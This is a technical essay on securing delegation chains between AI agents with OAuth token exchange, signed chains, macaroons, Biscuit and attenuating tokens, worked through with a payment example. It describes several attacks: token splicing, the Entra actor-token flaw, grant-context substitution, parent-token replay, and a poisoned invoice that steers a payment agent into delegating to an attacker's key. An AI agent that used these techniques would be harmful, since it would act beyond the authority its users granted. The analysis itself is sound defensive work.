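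The condition about how people use the history also seems too narrow. In another of Chhaya's scenarios, two companies, Acme and Globex, keep data on a shared platform. A splice makes Globex's agent the current actor for Acme, and the storage service lets it read Acme's data because Acme is the token's subject. The service follows section 4.1 because it doesn't check the earlier actors, but it still admits the wrong agent. The attacker's gain may be modest, though, since a compromised Acme agent could read the data itself and send Globex a copy. Splicing helps the attacker more where a service gives one agent privileges that others lack, or where investigators rely on the service's logs.

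### Three objections and the list's reply

Chhaya anticipated the objection that earlier actors are informational, so any harm would come from careless implementations. He replied that auditors depend on logged identities and that policy engines increasingly check how many hops separate a request from a human. His point about audits is sound because section 4.1 of the RFC restricts only access decisions. But a policy engine that admits or refuses requests by counting hops does not follow the RFC.

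Chhaya also expected the objection that OAuth already assumes a trustworthy server. He replied that the server in his attack is honest, and the intermediary deceives it with mismatched inputs. This reply is sound but incomplete, because a trustworthy server that reviewed each proposed handover would be harder to deceive. The remaining objection was that unsigned steps allow a server to remove names from a chain for privacy. Chhaya proposes that the server replace the missing step with a signed notice of the removal, because otherwise nobody can distinguish a privacy measure from an attack.

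Chhaya found the weakness by analysing the RFC's text with the help of two AI models, Claude and Gemini. His report shows that the RFC permits the exchange. It does not demonstrate an attack on a named product, so it leaves open how many deployed servers would allow the exchange.

Ayesha Dissanayaka, who was working on a draft about agents acting for users, replied on the list and agreed that the missing link between the two tokens was a "structural blind spot". But she objected to fixing the whole chain in advance, because an orchestrator often discovers which sub-agents it needs only while it works. She was considering having the server approve each new sub-agent when it was needed, either by policy or by asking the user.

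Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services was more critical, arguing in a message of 12 March that whether Agent-X may pass authority to Agent-N is a risk decision for each authorization server, and that no single rule would fit all of them. He suggested that agents tell the server more about what they intend to do, for example through "authorization_details", an existing OAuth parameter for structured permissions. This parameter would also help with a different problem in Dana's case, because "payments:write" cannot specify her payees and limits. Lombardo supported more security guidance but not more mandatory requirements, and he wanted any standard for chains of actors in a separate draft.

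Chiradeep Chhaya (2026) accepted in his answer that the complex cases depend on the deployment, and he reduced his request to "Just name the attacks", with recommended defaults for the few cases that have a clear answer. He argued that developers can't weigh a risk nobody has told them about. He also knew of no mainstream server that checks the integrity of delegation chains. This is a personal impression, not a survey, but the case for a written warning doesn't depend on it.

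### What "may_act" and audience checks prevent

The RFC's `may_act` claim is a partial defence. It identifies a party that may act for the token's subject. If the orchestrator's token contained `"may_act": {"sub": "payment-agent"}`, the server could refuse to exchange it for the travel agent, even if the travel agent's credential was genuine.

Jones and colleagues make this claim optional and only describe how a server might use it. The claim covers only identity, so an attacker who stole the payment agent's credential or took over the agent itself would pass the check. It also can't limit the payment agent to acting only until 16:00 or only for supplier B. Chhaya recommends using it to list every permitted actor, but the RFC defines it as an object that identifies one party, so a list would require an extension that both sides support. The server would also have to write a new "may_act"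 into each token it issues, or the protection would end after one hop.

Dissanayaka described an audience check that doesn't need a list. The audience of the subject token must match the subject of the actor token, so if Alice's token is addressed to Agent-X, the server rejects it when it arrives with Agent-N's credential. In reply, Chhaya agreed that this stops the mismatched exchange but pointed out that Agent-X could first ask for a new token addressed to Agent-N. If the server grants that token without checking whether Agent-X may delegate to Agent-N, it has made the splice for Agent-X.

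The rule is also hard to apply in practice. JWTs do not have to contain an audience, and if a token is addressed to several agents, any of them can pass the check. A large service may run dozens of copies of one agent, each with its own identifier, so a simple comparison of identifiers would reject legitimate copies. The rule would also reject the delegation example in the RFC, where the subject token is addressed to the authorization server and not to the actor. To follow the rule, Dana's server would have to address the orchestrator's token to the payment agent instead and still accept it for exchange.

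Chhaya recommends using both checks and having the server decide at each hop whether the agent may pass that authority to the next agent. Only that decision deals with the unapproved handover. The server could apply a policy, such as "the payment agent may delegate to executors in the accounts department", so Dana would not have to predict which executor the payment agent will choose.

### The Microsoft Entra flaw

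Chhaya's report cited CVE-2025-55241, a serious vulnerability at Microsoft, as evidence that similar failures happen in practice. Dirk-jan Mollema, who discovered it, described it in *One Token to rule them all* (2025). Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service, gives each customer organization its own separate area, called a tenant.

Some Microsoft services used undocumented "actor tokens" to call other services on a user's behalf. The email service Exchange, for instance, could get an actor token signed by Entra and valid for 24 hours. Exchange then placed it inside a second token, which identified the user to act as. Nobody signed that outer token, so Exchange could name any user in it.

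While preparing a conference talk, Mollema changed the tenant in the outer token to one that did not match his actor token. He expected Azure AD Graph, an older interface for managing Entra, to refuse the request, but it returned an error indicating that the user did not exist in that tenant. When he used the identifier of a user who did, the interface returned the data. He could then list the tenant's administrators and act as one of them.

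An attacker needed only the tenant's identifier, which is public, and a user's internal number. Microsoft assigned those numbers in sequence, and Mollema estimated that someone could guess one in minutes to hours. Reading data this way left no log in the victim's tenant. An actor token also bypassed the tenant's access policies, and nobody could revoke it during the 24 hours it was valid. Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide three days later. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records.

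The Microsoft flaw only loosely resembles splicing. In Chhaya's attack, an honest authorization server combines two genuine tokens and signs the result. At Microsoft, the application wrote the outer token itself, and no authorization server approved the combination. Lombardo made this objection on the list, attributing the flaw to the missing signature and the missing tenant check, and Chhaya conceded that he had overstated the connection.

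Lombardo also argued that enforcing signatures would have prevented the flaw, but that depends on who signs. A signature from Entra over the outer token would have helped, while one from the application would not have, because the attacker controlled the application's credential in a tenant of their own. More generally, the service in each of the two cases accepted a valid credential for the actor without establishing that this actor could act for this particular user.

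### A signed record for each handover

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller record to accompany the actor claim. It is an individual Internet-Draft, version -00, dated 6 June 2026, and it expires on 8 December 2026 unless they renew it. One of its four authors, Aaron Parecki of the identity company Okta, also works on several other OAuth drafts.

The draft adds a "delegation_chain" claim, a list with one record per handover between agents and the newest record first. Dana's token for the executor might contain this, with the signatures shortened:

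```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/executor" },
  "delegation_chain": [
    {
      "delegator_id": "spiffe://company.example/payment-agent",
      "delegatee_id": "spiffe://company.example/executor",
      "delegation_timestamp": 1796393940,
      "scope": "payments:write",
      "root_evidence_ref": "consent-4471",
      "delegator_signature": "eyJhbGci...",
      "as_signature": "eyJhbGci..."
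    }
  ]
}
```

A second record would follow for the orchestrator's handover to the payment agent. Each agent's identifier is a web-style address that the bank can use to find the agent's public key. A record can also contain a detailed policy and a short description of the task, and "root_evidence_ref" can point to the record of Dana's original consent.

The authorization server must sign every record to attest that it approved this handover at this time and on these terms. Inside one organization, the signature adds little protection against dishonest agents, because the same server already signs the whole token. It is more useful when an auditor needs to check one record separately from its token. The records can also preserve each hop's scope or policy, which a nested actor claim cannot do, but both fields are optional. If the server leaves them out, the bank sees only the final scope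 and has to trust that the server let no hop widen it.

The draft also changes how an agent requests a handover. The payment agent submits its own token and names the executor, so it never needs to hold the executor's credential. The server must check that the token permits delegation, that the requested scope is no wider than before and that the executor's identifier is genuine and active. When the executor calls the bank, the bank must confirm that the caller is the agent in the newest record. An agent that names an innocent third party as the recipient therefore gains nothing unless it can also log in as that party.

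Dana's approval of the executor is a separate matter. The draft recommends that the server ask the user the first time an agent delegates to a new agent, and for every high-risk operation, including financial transactions, even if the user has authorized the agent before. Read strictly, this would prompt Dana each time the payment agent passed an invoice to the executor, and she would probably soon stop reading the prompts. The draft also lets the server skip the question when a standing authorization covers the handover, but it does not specify which rule applies to a payment that is both high-risk and covered.

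The delegating agent can confirm the handover with its own signature. Liu and colleagues recommend this but do not require it. They intend the signature to stop a malicious server from inventing a handover and an agent from later denying one it made. A bank that trusted the server completely could do without the signature.

Version -00 leaves this confirmation unfinished. It defines no request parameter for the payment agent to send its signature to the server. In addition, the signature covers the two agents, the time and the optional fields, but not the user. If a record had no reference to Dana's consent, a dishonest server could reuse it in a token for somebody else, if the times and neighbouring records fitted. Making the reference compulsory or adding the user to the signed fields would prevent this reuse.

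The draft is also inconsistent about where the chain begins. Its main description starts the list with the first handover between agents, so Dana's grant to the orchestrator has no record of its own, but a later passage on security includes the user's grant as a record. Two implementers could therefore disagree about whether the same chain exceeds the draft's recommended limit of five hops.

That limit is partly due to the size of the records, which Liu and colleagues estimate at 500 to 1,000 bytes each. Five hops would add 2.5 to 5 kilobytes, and many web proxies accept only 8 kilobytes of request headers. A server can instead store the chain and put a reference to it in the token, but then the bank has to fetch the chain before checking it.

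Other drafts address the same gap. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026; individual draft -01, 15 June) defines six profiles that differ in how much of the path they disclose. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026; author's copy of 27 April, expiry date 29 October) adds a signed receipt for each hop. For handovers between organizations, Liu and colleagues build on *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (2026), an IETF working-group draft that was open for final comments until 11 May.

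### Transaction tokens within one domain

At the bank, a gateway receives the executor's request, a fraud-screening service examines it and a ledger service moves the money. If the gateway forwarded only the payment details, the ledger service would have to trust that someone had checked Dana's authority. If it forwarded the executor's token, every internal service would hold a credential that the gateway accepts.

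Transaction tokens are meant for this situation. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) is much closer to becoming a standard than the individual drafts. Version -11, dated 30 July 2026, is a draft of the IETF's OAuth working group. The group has reached consensus on it and planned to submit it in December to the IESG, which approves IETF standards.

Within one trusted domain, such as the bank's own systems, a transaction token preserves the identities of the user and the software involved, along with the authorization context, throughout a chain of internal calls, according to the abstract in the IETF's notice of version -08 (2026). If the bank included the payee and the amount in that context, the ledger could check them against the payment before making it. This check would detect whether a faulty component between the gateway and the ledger had changed the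 payee, which DPoP alone would not detect.

The bank's transaction token would not by itself show how authority passed from the orchestrator to the executor, since that happened before the request arrived. A separate individual Internet-Draft on transaction tokens for agents extends the idea to agents that work together within one domain. A central service replaces the token each time work passes from one agent to another, updating a claim that describes the agents' context but leaving the original subject and actor claims unchanged.

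Keeping the actor fixed protects the record of who began the transaction, but it differs from ordinary token exchange. In Dana's case, the actor claim would still identify the orchestrator after the work reached the executor. A service that followed section 4.1 of the RFC would treat the orchestrator as the current actor and might apply the wrong agent's permissions. Services that accept both kinds of token would need to distinguish them before reading the actor claim.

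### When a central server suits the task

An authorization server that takes part in every handover can apply one policy to all of them. For example, the company can allow only executors from the accounts department to receive payment authority, and it can change that rule without updating any agent. If Dana notices a suspicious invoice at 15:10 and withdraws her approval, the server can refuse the next exchange. However, an executor that already holds a five-minute token can keep using it until it expires, unless the bank checks each token with the server.

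Every hop requires a call to the server. The two extra calls for Dana's payment add little delay, since the agents' language models probably take longer to respond than the server does. But a job that starts a thousand sub-agents needs a thousand exchanges, and if those sub-agents delegate in turn, the delays add up along each path. Reliability may be a greater concern than delay. Chhaya observed in his discussion with Dissanayaka that an outage of the server would stop all delegation between agents, not just new logins. The server also becomes the most valuable target for attackers, because anyone who controls its signing key can forge a complete chain of delegation from Dana to any agent, unless the bank also requires the agents' signatures.

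The design therefore fits tasks like Dana's, which have few hops, serious consequences if something goes wrong, and one organization that everyone involved already trusts to run the server. It fits less well where agents lose their connection or create many short-lived helpers. Those agents may need to sign the next token themselves and link it to the previous one with a parent hash.

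## Letting each agent issue the next token itself

At 15:19 the payment agent has its own token and the matching private key, so it can write the executor's token and sign it without contacting a server. The bank has no record of the payment agent's key, but the payment agent's token contains the public half, and the orchestrator signed that token with a key whose public half is in the root grant. The bank can start from its trust anchor and find in each token the key it needs to check the next one.

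Delegation of this kind dates from the 1990s, and the older designs explain many of the choices in the current drafts for AI agents.

### Certificates that pass authority from key to key

SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure) certificates grant permissions to keys, whereas most certificates only connect a key to a name. Ellison and colleagues (1999), in *SPKI Certificate Theory* (RFC 2693, an Experimental document), reduce each certificate to five fields: the issuer's key I, the subject's key S, a yes-or-no value D for whether the subject may delegate, the authorization A, and the validity dates V. A verifier combines two certificates like this:

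```
(I1, S1, D1, A1, V1) + (I2, S2, D2, A2, V2)
   = (I1, S2, D2, A1 ∩ A2, V1 ∩ V2)

provided that S1 = I2, D1 is true and both intersections succeed
```

Suppose the company's key lets the orchestrator's key pay suppliers A, B and C up to €2,000 each until 17:00 and delegate that authority. The orchestrator's key gives the payment agent's key the same authority, including permission to delegate. The payment agent's key then lets the executor's key pay supplier B up to €1,800 until 15:30, without permission to delegate. Applying the rule twice reduces these three grants to a single statement that the company's key lets the executor's key pay supplier B up to €1,800 until 15:30. If the payment agent had written €4,000 instead, the intersection would have been €2,000, because an agent can't pass on more authority than it has. Whoever performs the reduction can also sign the result as a new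 certificate, so the bank's gateway could check the chain once and send the ledger service only that certificate.

Ellison and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a firewall that protects a military network. A conventional firewall would need a huge list of everyone allowed through, plus rules about who may edit which part of the list. A firewall using SPKI needs only one entry, for the US Secretary of Defense's key. The Secretary signs certificates for subordinates, who sign certificates for theirs, until an enlisted man receives permission to use one protocol but cannot pass that permission on. Such a firewall could fit in a sealed, hand-held device.

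The SPKI group considered a numerical limit on the length of a chain but rejected it because nobody could predict the right depth. A user might always need one more level, such as a temporary key for a laptop. A depth limit also doesn't restrict how many parties receive authority at each level. The drafts for AI agents have nevertheless brought numerical limits back. Niyikiza, whose tokens have such a limit, warns that setting it too low encourages agents to share a broad token when they should derive a narrow one. SPKI's simpler yes-or-no control can also be evaded, because a holder who isn't allowed to delegate can still lend out its private key or sign whatever somebody else asks it to.

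Proxy certificates brought the idea to X.509, the certificate format that secure websites use. *X.509 Proxy Certificate Profile* (Tuecke et al., 2004; RFC 3820, a standards-track document) defines a proxy certificate as one that derives from an ordinary user's certificate, or from another proxy certificate, and is signed with that certificate's key. Grid computing, in which researchers ran jobs on machines at several institutions, used proxy certificates heavily. An overnight job might need to fetch data from another site after the researcher had gone home. The job created its own key pair and the researcher signed a short-lived proxy certificate for it, while her long-term key stayed on her own computer. The job could sign further proxies for its parts. The format was meant for restricted delegation, but it also allowed a proxy to inherit all of its owner's rights, which comes close to impersonation.

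### Macaroons and Biscuit

Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, need no public keys. They use HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short tag that nobody can compute without the key. The issuer keeps a secret K and computes a tag for the token's identifier. Any holder can then add a caveat, meaning a condition on the token's use, by computing a new tag with the old tag as the key:

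```
sig_0 = HMAC(K, id)
sig_i = HMAC(sig_(i-1), caveat_i)
```

Suppose the bank issues a macaroon for Dana's grant with three caveats: the payee must be A, B or C, the amount must not exceed €2,000, and the time must be before 17:00. The orchestrator receives the identifier, the caveats and sig_3, and passes them to the payment agent. The payment agent adds the caveat "the payee is supplier B", computes sig_4 from sig_3, and gives the executor the four caveats and sig_4, but not sig_3. The executor can add a fifth caveat in the same way but cannot remove the fourth, because it would need sig_3, which it cannot feasibly compute from sig_4. To check the request, the bank recomputes every tag from K, compares the last one with the tag it received, and checks that the request meets all four caveats.

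The weakness of macaroons is that anyone who can check one can also issue one, because both require K. If a second bank had to accept Dana's grant, it would need K and could then issue itself an unlimited grant. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, makes this objection and also argues that caveats are too simple to express a deadline or a budget. The second objection seems mistaken, because Niyikiza describes caveats as free-form conditions, and the 17:00 deadline above is an ordinary example. However, free-form conditions require the service to understand whatever an agent writes.

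Biscuit, a token format from the Eclipse Foundation, gets a similar result with public keys. A Biscuit token is a series of signed blocks. The issuer creates a new key pair, puts the new public key in the first block, signs that block with its root key and sends the new private key with the token. To add a block, the payment agent creates another key pair, puts the new public key in the block and signs the block with the private key it received. It then discards that private key and passes on only the newest one. The executor cannot remove the payment agent's block, because the shorter token would work only with the private key that the payment agent discarded.

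Any service that has the issuer's public key can check a Biscuit token without being able to forge one. But like a macaroon, a Biscuit token is normally a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it. The token includes the newest private key, which a holder can replace with a final signature. This seals the token so that no one can add more blocks, but a copy of it still works.

### Writing the executor's token

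Niyikiza's Attenuating Authorization Tokens also form a chain of signatures, but no agent shares its private key. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft (version -01, 15 June 2026) that no IETF group has adopted.

Suppose the company's authorization server issued the root token to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator derived a token for the payment agent with the same payees, limit and deadline. At 15:19 the payment agent writes this token for the executor, shown here with the keys and digests shortened:

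```json
{
  "jti": "executor-0031",
  "iss": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:jwk-thumbprint:sha-256:Pq7k...",
  "iat": 1796393940,
  "exp": 1796394240,
  "del_depth": 2,
  "del_max_depth": 2,
  "par_hash": "mB41...",
  "cnf": {
    "jwk": { "kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519", "x": "e9Xw..." }
  },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
    "tools": {
      "https://api.bank.example/pay": {
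        "payee": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "account-B" },
        "amount": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": 1800 }
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The payment agent produces it as follows.

1. It obtains the executor's public key, which goes into the "cnf" field. This makes the executor the holder of the new token.

2. It chooses the permissions. Its own token allows three payees and any amount up to €2,000, and it narrows these to one account and exactly €1,800.

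3. It sets the expiry to 15:24. Any time up to 17:00, when its own token expires, would be valid.

4. It adds one to its own depth, which gives 2. The root token set the maximum depth at 2, so the executor cannot derive a further token.

5. It computes a SHA-256 digest of its own token's header and claims, and writes the result into "par_hash".

6. It signs the token with the private key that matches the public key in its own token. The "iss" field contains a fingerprint of that key.

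The payment agent then sends the executor the new token and the two before it, because the bank needs all three. Niyikiza estimates that one token is 1 to 4 kilobytes. Even a chain of two will often exceed web proxies' limit on request headers, so the draft recommends putting the chain in the request body.

To make the payment, the executor signs a fresh proof with its own key. Unlike a DPoP signature, this proof covers the tool's name and all the arguments, including the payee and the amount. If a component changed the payee on the way, the check would fail. The executor can still sign several proofs for the same payment before 15:24, so the bank needs another way to detect that it has already paid the invoice.

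### One key with two parent tokens

The parent hash matters when one agent works for several people, even though the payment agent's signature already connects the executor's token to the payment agent.

Suppose Dana's colleague Marek has also authorized payments of up to €2,000 to supplier B until 18:00. His orchestrator uses the same payment agent, which has only one key. The payment agent now holds one token derived from Dana's grant and another from Marek's. The executor did a job for Marek that morning, so it has a copy of his chain. At 15:20 it takes the token that the payment agent wrote for Dana's invoice, places it after Marek's tokens, and presents them together to the bank.

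Without a parent hash, every check succeeds. The signature on the executor's token is valid under the payment agent's key, and Marek's chain contains that key too. The depth is right, the token expires before Marek's deadline, and the payment is within his limits. The bank pays €1,800 on Marek's authority for an invoice he never approved. If Dana had cancelled her grant at 15:18, the executor could have evaded the cancellation the same way.

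Niyikiza calls this grant-context substitution. Nobody gains wider authority, but the payment ends up under the wrong person's grant. The parent hash prevents this because the executor's token contains the digest of the token from Dana's chain, and Marek's token has a different digest. Biscuit avoids the problem by using a fresh key pair for every block, so no key ever has two parents.

The payment agent can still choose the wrong parent token. If it confuses the two jobs, it can derive a valid token from Marek's grant to pay Dana's invoice. Hashes can't detect that mistake, so the software that tracks jobs, not a language model, has to select the parent token.

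### What happens to the parent token

Niyikiza announced version -01 on the IETF's OAuth mailing list the day it was published. Neil Madden (2026) replied, asking why it didn't simply use macaroons and what would stop an agent at the end of the chain from replaying one of the parent tokens.

Niyikiza answered that the tokens are meant to cross trust boundaries. The service checking a chain often didn't issue the root, and it should not have to share a secret with the issuer or call it. Signatures let any service check the chain with a public key. That is a good reason in Dana's case, where the company issues the root and the bank checks it. It is weaker where a single company runs both the issuer and every tool, because one service could hold K and check macaroons for all the others, although it would then have to take part in every request.

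Madden's question about replay concerned a property he called backtracking resistance. When an agent adds a caveat to a macaroon, the new tag replaces the old one, so the next agent never receives the broader token in a usable form. With Niyikiza's tokens, however, the executor receives the payment agent's token and the orchestrator's token in full, and both remain valid until 17:00. Madden observed that the executor had to prove possession of a key only for the last token, and he saw nothing protecting the earlier ones.

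Niyikiza replied that every token in the chain names a holder key. If the executor drops the last two tokens and presents the root token alone, the bank will require a proof signed with the orchestrator's key, which the executor does not have. This answers Madden's question about replay, and Niyikiza conceded that the draft should explain it more clearly.

Niyikiza also defended keeping the parent valid, because an orchestrator often derives several narrow tokens for different sub-agents while still using its own. That's true, but macaroons allow the same thing, since an agent that adds a caveat can keep a copy of the original. The difference is that an agent receiving a narrower macaroon can't reconstruct the parent, while one receiving a narrower token in Niyikiza's design has the parent but lacks the key.

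The better choice depends on what an attacker obtains. Someone who finds the executor's macaroon in a log can use it immediately, but a copy of Niyikiza's chain would be useless to them. However, every agent further down that chain has received the root token, and an attacker who combines it with the orchestrator's stolen private key can use the full grant until it expires or somebody revokes it. Niyikiza acknowledged this risk and agreed that the tokens lack the macaroons' backtracking property. The promised comparison had not appeared by October, when version -01 was still the latest.

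Holder keys also don't help when an agent signs something it shouldn't. A poisoned invoice might cause the payment agent to derive a token for an attacker's public key. The draft doesn't restrict who the next holder may be, so the bank would accept that token. The attacker could pay only suppliers A, B and C, up to €2,000 at a time, but could do so without further help from the payment agent.

### A close relative with a gap

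*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) uses the same parent hash and many of the same field names. It is an individual Internet-Draft (version -01, September 2026) that expires on 7 March 2027. Asor wants the two drafts to converge.

For now they differ in ways that would matter to the bank. Asor's tokens must include a subject, so they could identify Dana, while Niyikiza's do not identify her. But Asor's rules do not require a child token to repeat its parent's subject, so the payment agent could put Marek's name in the executor's token. A cautious bank would read the name only from the root token. Asor also relies on DPoP for the executor's proof, so the executor's signature would not cover the payee or the amount.

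More seriously, version -01 never requires the holder of a parent token to sign its child, though Asor presumably intends this. The root token has to verify under a trusted key, but every other token needs only a valid signature. If a bank accepted any valid signature, anyone with a copy of Dana's root token could hash it, write a child token containing that hash for a key of their own, and sign it themselves. The hash identifies the child's parent, but the bank also needs the parent holder's signature to know that the holder agreed.

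The shared field names could also cause errors. In Niyikiza's draft, a "del_max_depth" of 2 allows two derived tokens after the root, which is enough for Dana's chain. Asor's rule requires the last token's position to be lower than "del_max_depth", so the same value allows only one derived token. A bank that used Asor's rule would reject the executor's request.

Asor addresses Madden's concern in a passage on parent tokens that stay valid. It recommends short lifetimes, holder keys and a published list of revoked tokens. It also lists the parent hash as a remedy, but the hash only stops someone from attaching a child token to a different parent. It doesn't stop a thief who has the parent's key.

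### The Agent Identity Protocol

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which Prakash published in March 2026, builds on Biscuit. It has working code in Python and Rust, and defines how to carry a token over plain HTTP, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents. AIP uses a signed JWT for a single handover and a Biscuit token for longer chains. Each delegating agent adds a block to the Biscuit token with the next agent's identifier, the narrower permissions and a required reason for delegating.

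In Dana's case, her company's system would sign the opening block, and the orchestrator would add a delegation block for the payment agent. The payment agent would then add another for the executor, perhaps with the explanation "pay invoice from supplier B". The default maximum of three delegation blocks leaves room for one more.

AIP does not require the executor to prove possession of a key when it makes a request. Prakash acknowledges that someone who captures a token can replay it until it expires, and relies on encrypted connections and lifetimes of under an hour to limit the damage. Anyone who found a newly issued token in a log could therefore use it for almost an hour. According to Prakash, each agent signs its block with its own key. In ordinary Biscuit, it would sign with the one-time key that came with the token, which anyone with a copy also has. Prakash does not explain how these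 two ways of signing fit together, so it is unclear how reliably a block's signature identifies the agent that added it.

Prakash measured the cost of the protocol on one laptop:

| Test | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check a chain with five delegation blocks, Python | 100 | 2,196 bytes, 0.447 ms |
| Check a chain with five delegation blocks, Rust | 100 | 2,448 bytes, 0.745 ms |
| Call a tool over local HTTP | 100 | 0.301 ms without authentication, 0.481 ms with a chained token |
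| Delegate from an orchestrator to a specialist, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2.35 ms of a total of 2,749 ms |

Each block added about 340 to 380 bytes, far less than one of Niyikiza's tokens. The time to check a chain also grew in proportion to its length. In the test with real language models, the protocol accounted for 0.086% of the total time, so the cryptography is very unlikely to slow agents down noticeably. Rust is usually the faster language, but the Rust version was slower here, which Prakash attributes to a more thorough evaluation of the token's policies. This is slightly worrying because the two versions are supposed to reach identical decisions.

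The tests do not measure how much time AIP saves over asking an authorization server for each token, which would be the most useful comparison for anyone choosing between the designs. Prakash lists a comparison with OAuth as future work, along with trials between organizations. In the HTTP test, calls to the tool stayed on one machine, so the figures leave out real network delays.

Prakash also ran 600 simulated attacks, 100 in each of six categories. The attacker tried to use a tool outside the granted scope, exceed the maximum depth, present an expired token, use a token signed with the wrong key, delegate with an empty explanation, or alter a token. AIP rejected every attempt. A plain signed JWT stopped every kind of attack except excessive depth and empty explanations.

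These results are weaker than they appear. Each category repeats essentially the same check 100 times, so they are closer to six tests than to 600. The plain JWT failed in two categories because it has no rules about depth or explanations, which are AIP's own requirements. None of the six categories involved a stolen but still valid token, the attack AIP is most exposed to.

The signatures prevent anyone from altering an earlier block, but the service enforces the limit on scope by evaluating the policies in every block. Prakash describes this limit as a cryptographic guarantee, but also lists a verifier that skips the evaluation as a threat.

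### Where the design fits

Agents that issue their own tokens avoid the delays and outages of a central server, so the design suits jobs with many quick handovers and agents with unreliable connections. It also suits services that belong to another organization and can't call the issuer.

However, the company loses control over individual handovers. The authorization server receives no information about the executor, so it cannot apply a rule such as "only executors in the accounts department may make payments". The bank would have to enforce that rule when it checked the chain, but the chain identifies the executor only by a key.

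Some engineers also distrust tokens not issued by an authorization server. In an earlier discussion of internal tokens on the OAuth list, Yaron Zehavi (2025) worried that an attacker could take over an application component, especially one exposed to the internet, and use it to issue tokens with malicious contents. Enforcing narrowing along the chain partly addresses this, because a compromised payment agent cannot create more authority than it already has, though it can still give that authority to the wrong party.

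Managing keys is the greater practical burden, because every sub-agent needs its own, even if it exists for only a few seconds. Creating a key pair takes almost no time, but keeping the private half safe is harder. If the orchestrator, the payment agent and the executor all run as parts of one program, an attacker who can read the program's memory gets all three keys, and the narrower tokens further down the chain protect nothing. Niyikiza recommends separate keys for agents that plan and agents that call tools. The bank can't check this, because a key in a token doesn't show where its private half is stored. Each deployment has to handle generating, storing and replacing keys itself.

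AIP makes the problem worse for short-lived agents. Prakash has the orchestrator generate the sub-agent's key pair, so the orchestrator could keep a copy and act as the sub-agent. Niyikiza assumes that agents on different sides of a handover never share private keys. Having the executor create its own pair and send only the public key is safer, but then the payment agent has to be sure that the key came from the executor.

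Special hardware can make a key much harder to steal. In an individual Internet-Draft dated 1 February 2026, Ritz (2026) proposes an extension to DPoP that keeps an identity key sealed until the device answers a challenge with fresh evidence of its condition. For an agent that makes one payment and then shuts down, this exchange could take more time than the agent saved by issuing the token itself.

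It makes sense to match each key's protection to what the key can do. The orchestrator's key controls Dana's whole grant until 17:00, so it belongs in secure hardware, or at least in a separate signing service that the language model cannot reach directly. The executor's key works for one supplier and one amount for five minutes, so ordinary memory is probably enough if the executor runs in a separate process and deletes the key when it finishes.

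## Narrowing authority at each hop

The token that the payment agent wrote for the executor at 15:19 permits one payment of €1,800 to supplier B. A person can easily see that this is narrower than the payment agent's own authority, which covers three suppliers and up to €2,000 per payment. The bank's software must determine this automatically, for tokens that nobody at the bank has seen before, and must never classify a wider token as narrower.

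### What counts as narrower

A call consists of a tool and the values of its arguments, such as `pay` with payee account-B and amount 1,800. Let C(T) be the set of all calls that token T permits. Narrowing then means that

```
C(child) ⊆ C(parent)
```

The child may permit only calls that the parent also permits. Niyikiza accepts a child with exactly its parent's authority, which is useful for moving a job to a new key, though it uses up one hop. If every link in Dana's chain passes this test, the executor's token cannot permit anything that her root grant forbids.

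The bank runs the test by comparing rules. For each argument, it checks whether every value that satisfies the child's rule also satisfies the parent's. It can't list every possible call, because in whole cents there are 200,000 possible payments of up to €2,000 to supplier B alone, and a free-text payment reference would make the number practically unlimited.

Niyikiza's individual Internet-Draft (version -01, 15 June 2026, due to expire on 17 December) defines these comparisons for nine types of constraint. The main ones work as follows:

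| Type | Parent's rule | Legal child | Illegal child |
|---|---|---|---|
| `exact` | Amount is 1,800 | Amount is 1,800 | Amount is 1,750 |
| `range` | Amount from 0 to 2,000 | From 0 to 500, or exactly 1,800 | From 0 to 2,500, or from 0 with no maximum |
| `one_of` | Payee is A, B or C | A or B, or exactly B | B or D |
| `not_one_of` | Any payee except D | Any except D and E | Any except E |
| `all` | Payee is A, B or C, and is not C | Payee is exactly B, and is not C | Payee is A, B or C |
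| `any` | Payee is exactly A, or exactly B | Payee is exactly A | Payee is exactly A, or exactly D |

The child in the first row is illegal even though it would pay less, because a parent that permits exactly €1,800 does not permit €1,750. A range with a maximum of 2,000 and no minimum admits −500, so Dana's grant should set a minimum too. The other three types are a wildcard, which accepts any value, and two for arguments that are lists. If the bank accepted batches of payees, for example, a child could shorten the list of permitted payees but not add to it.

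The bank must refuse any pairing of types that the draft does not list as legal, even when the child is narrower. Suppose a colleague's grant permits any payee except D. The payment agent cannot narrow it to "exactly B", because the draft doesn't let an exact value replace an exclusion. The issuer can avoid this problem by putting the exclusion inside an `all` constraint, which lets a child keep the exclusion and add "exactly B".

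For combined constraints, the draft requires a separate child rule, at least as strict, for each parent rule. Suppose the parent's `all` contains a company limit of €2,000 and a departmental limit of €1,000, and the child's contains limits of €500 and €1,500. If the software pairs the €2,000 limit with the first child limit that fits, €500, it has only the €1,500 limit left to pair with the €1,000 limit, and it rejects a valid child. The draft therefore requires the software to try other pairings until one works or none remain.

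Niyikiza considers these comparison rules the novel part of the design, since the rest relies on established methods. An automated search covering up to eight constraints and eight values has found no counterexamples. That is encouraging, but a bank could still implement the rules wrongly. Niyikiza tells developers to test every combination of parent and child type, or 81 for nine types.

### Edits that look like restrictions

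Leaving a constraint out is the most dangerous mistake, because in Asor's individual draft (version -01, September 2026, due to expire on 7 March 2027) a missing constraint means no limit. If the payment agent's token caps the amount at €2,000 and the executor's token constrains only the payee, the executor's token permits any amount, so the bank must refuse it. A programmer could easily miss this by writing a loop that compares each of the child token's constraints with the parent's, since the missing limit would never be checked. The loop has to go through the parent token's constraints instead.

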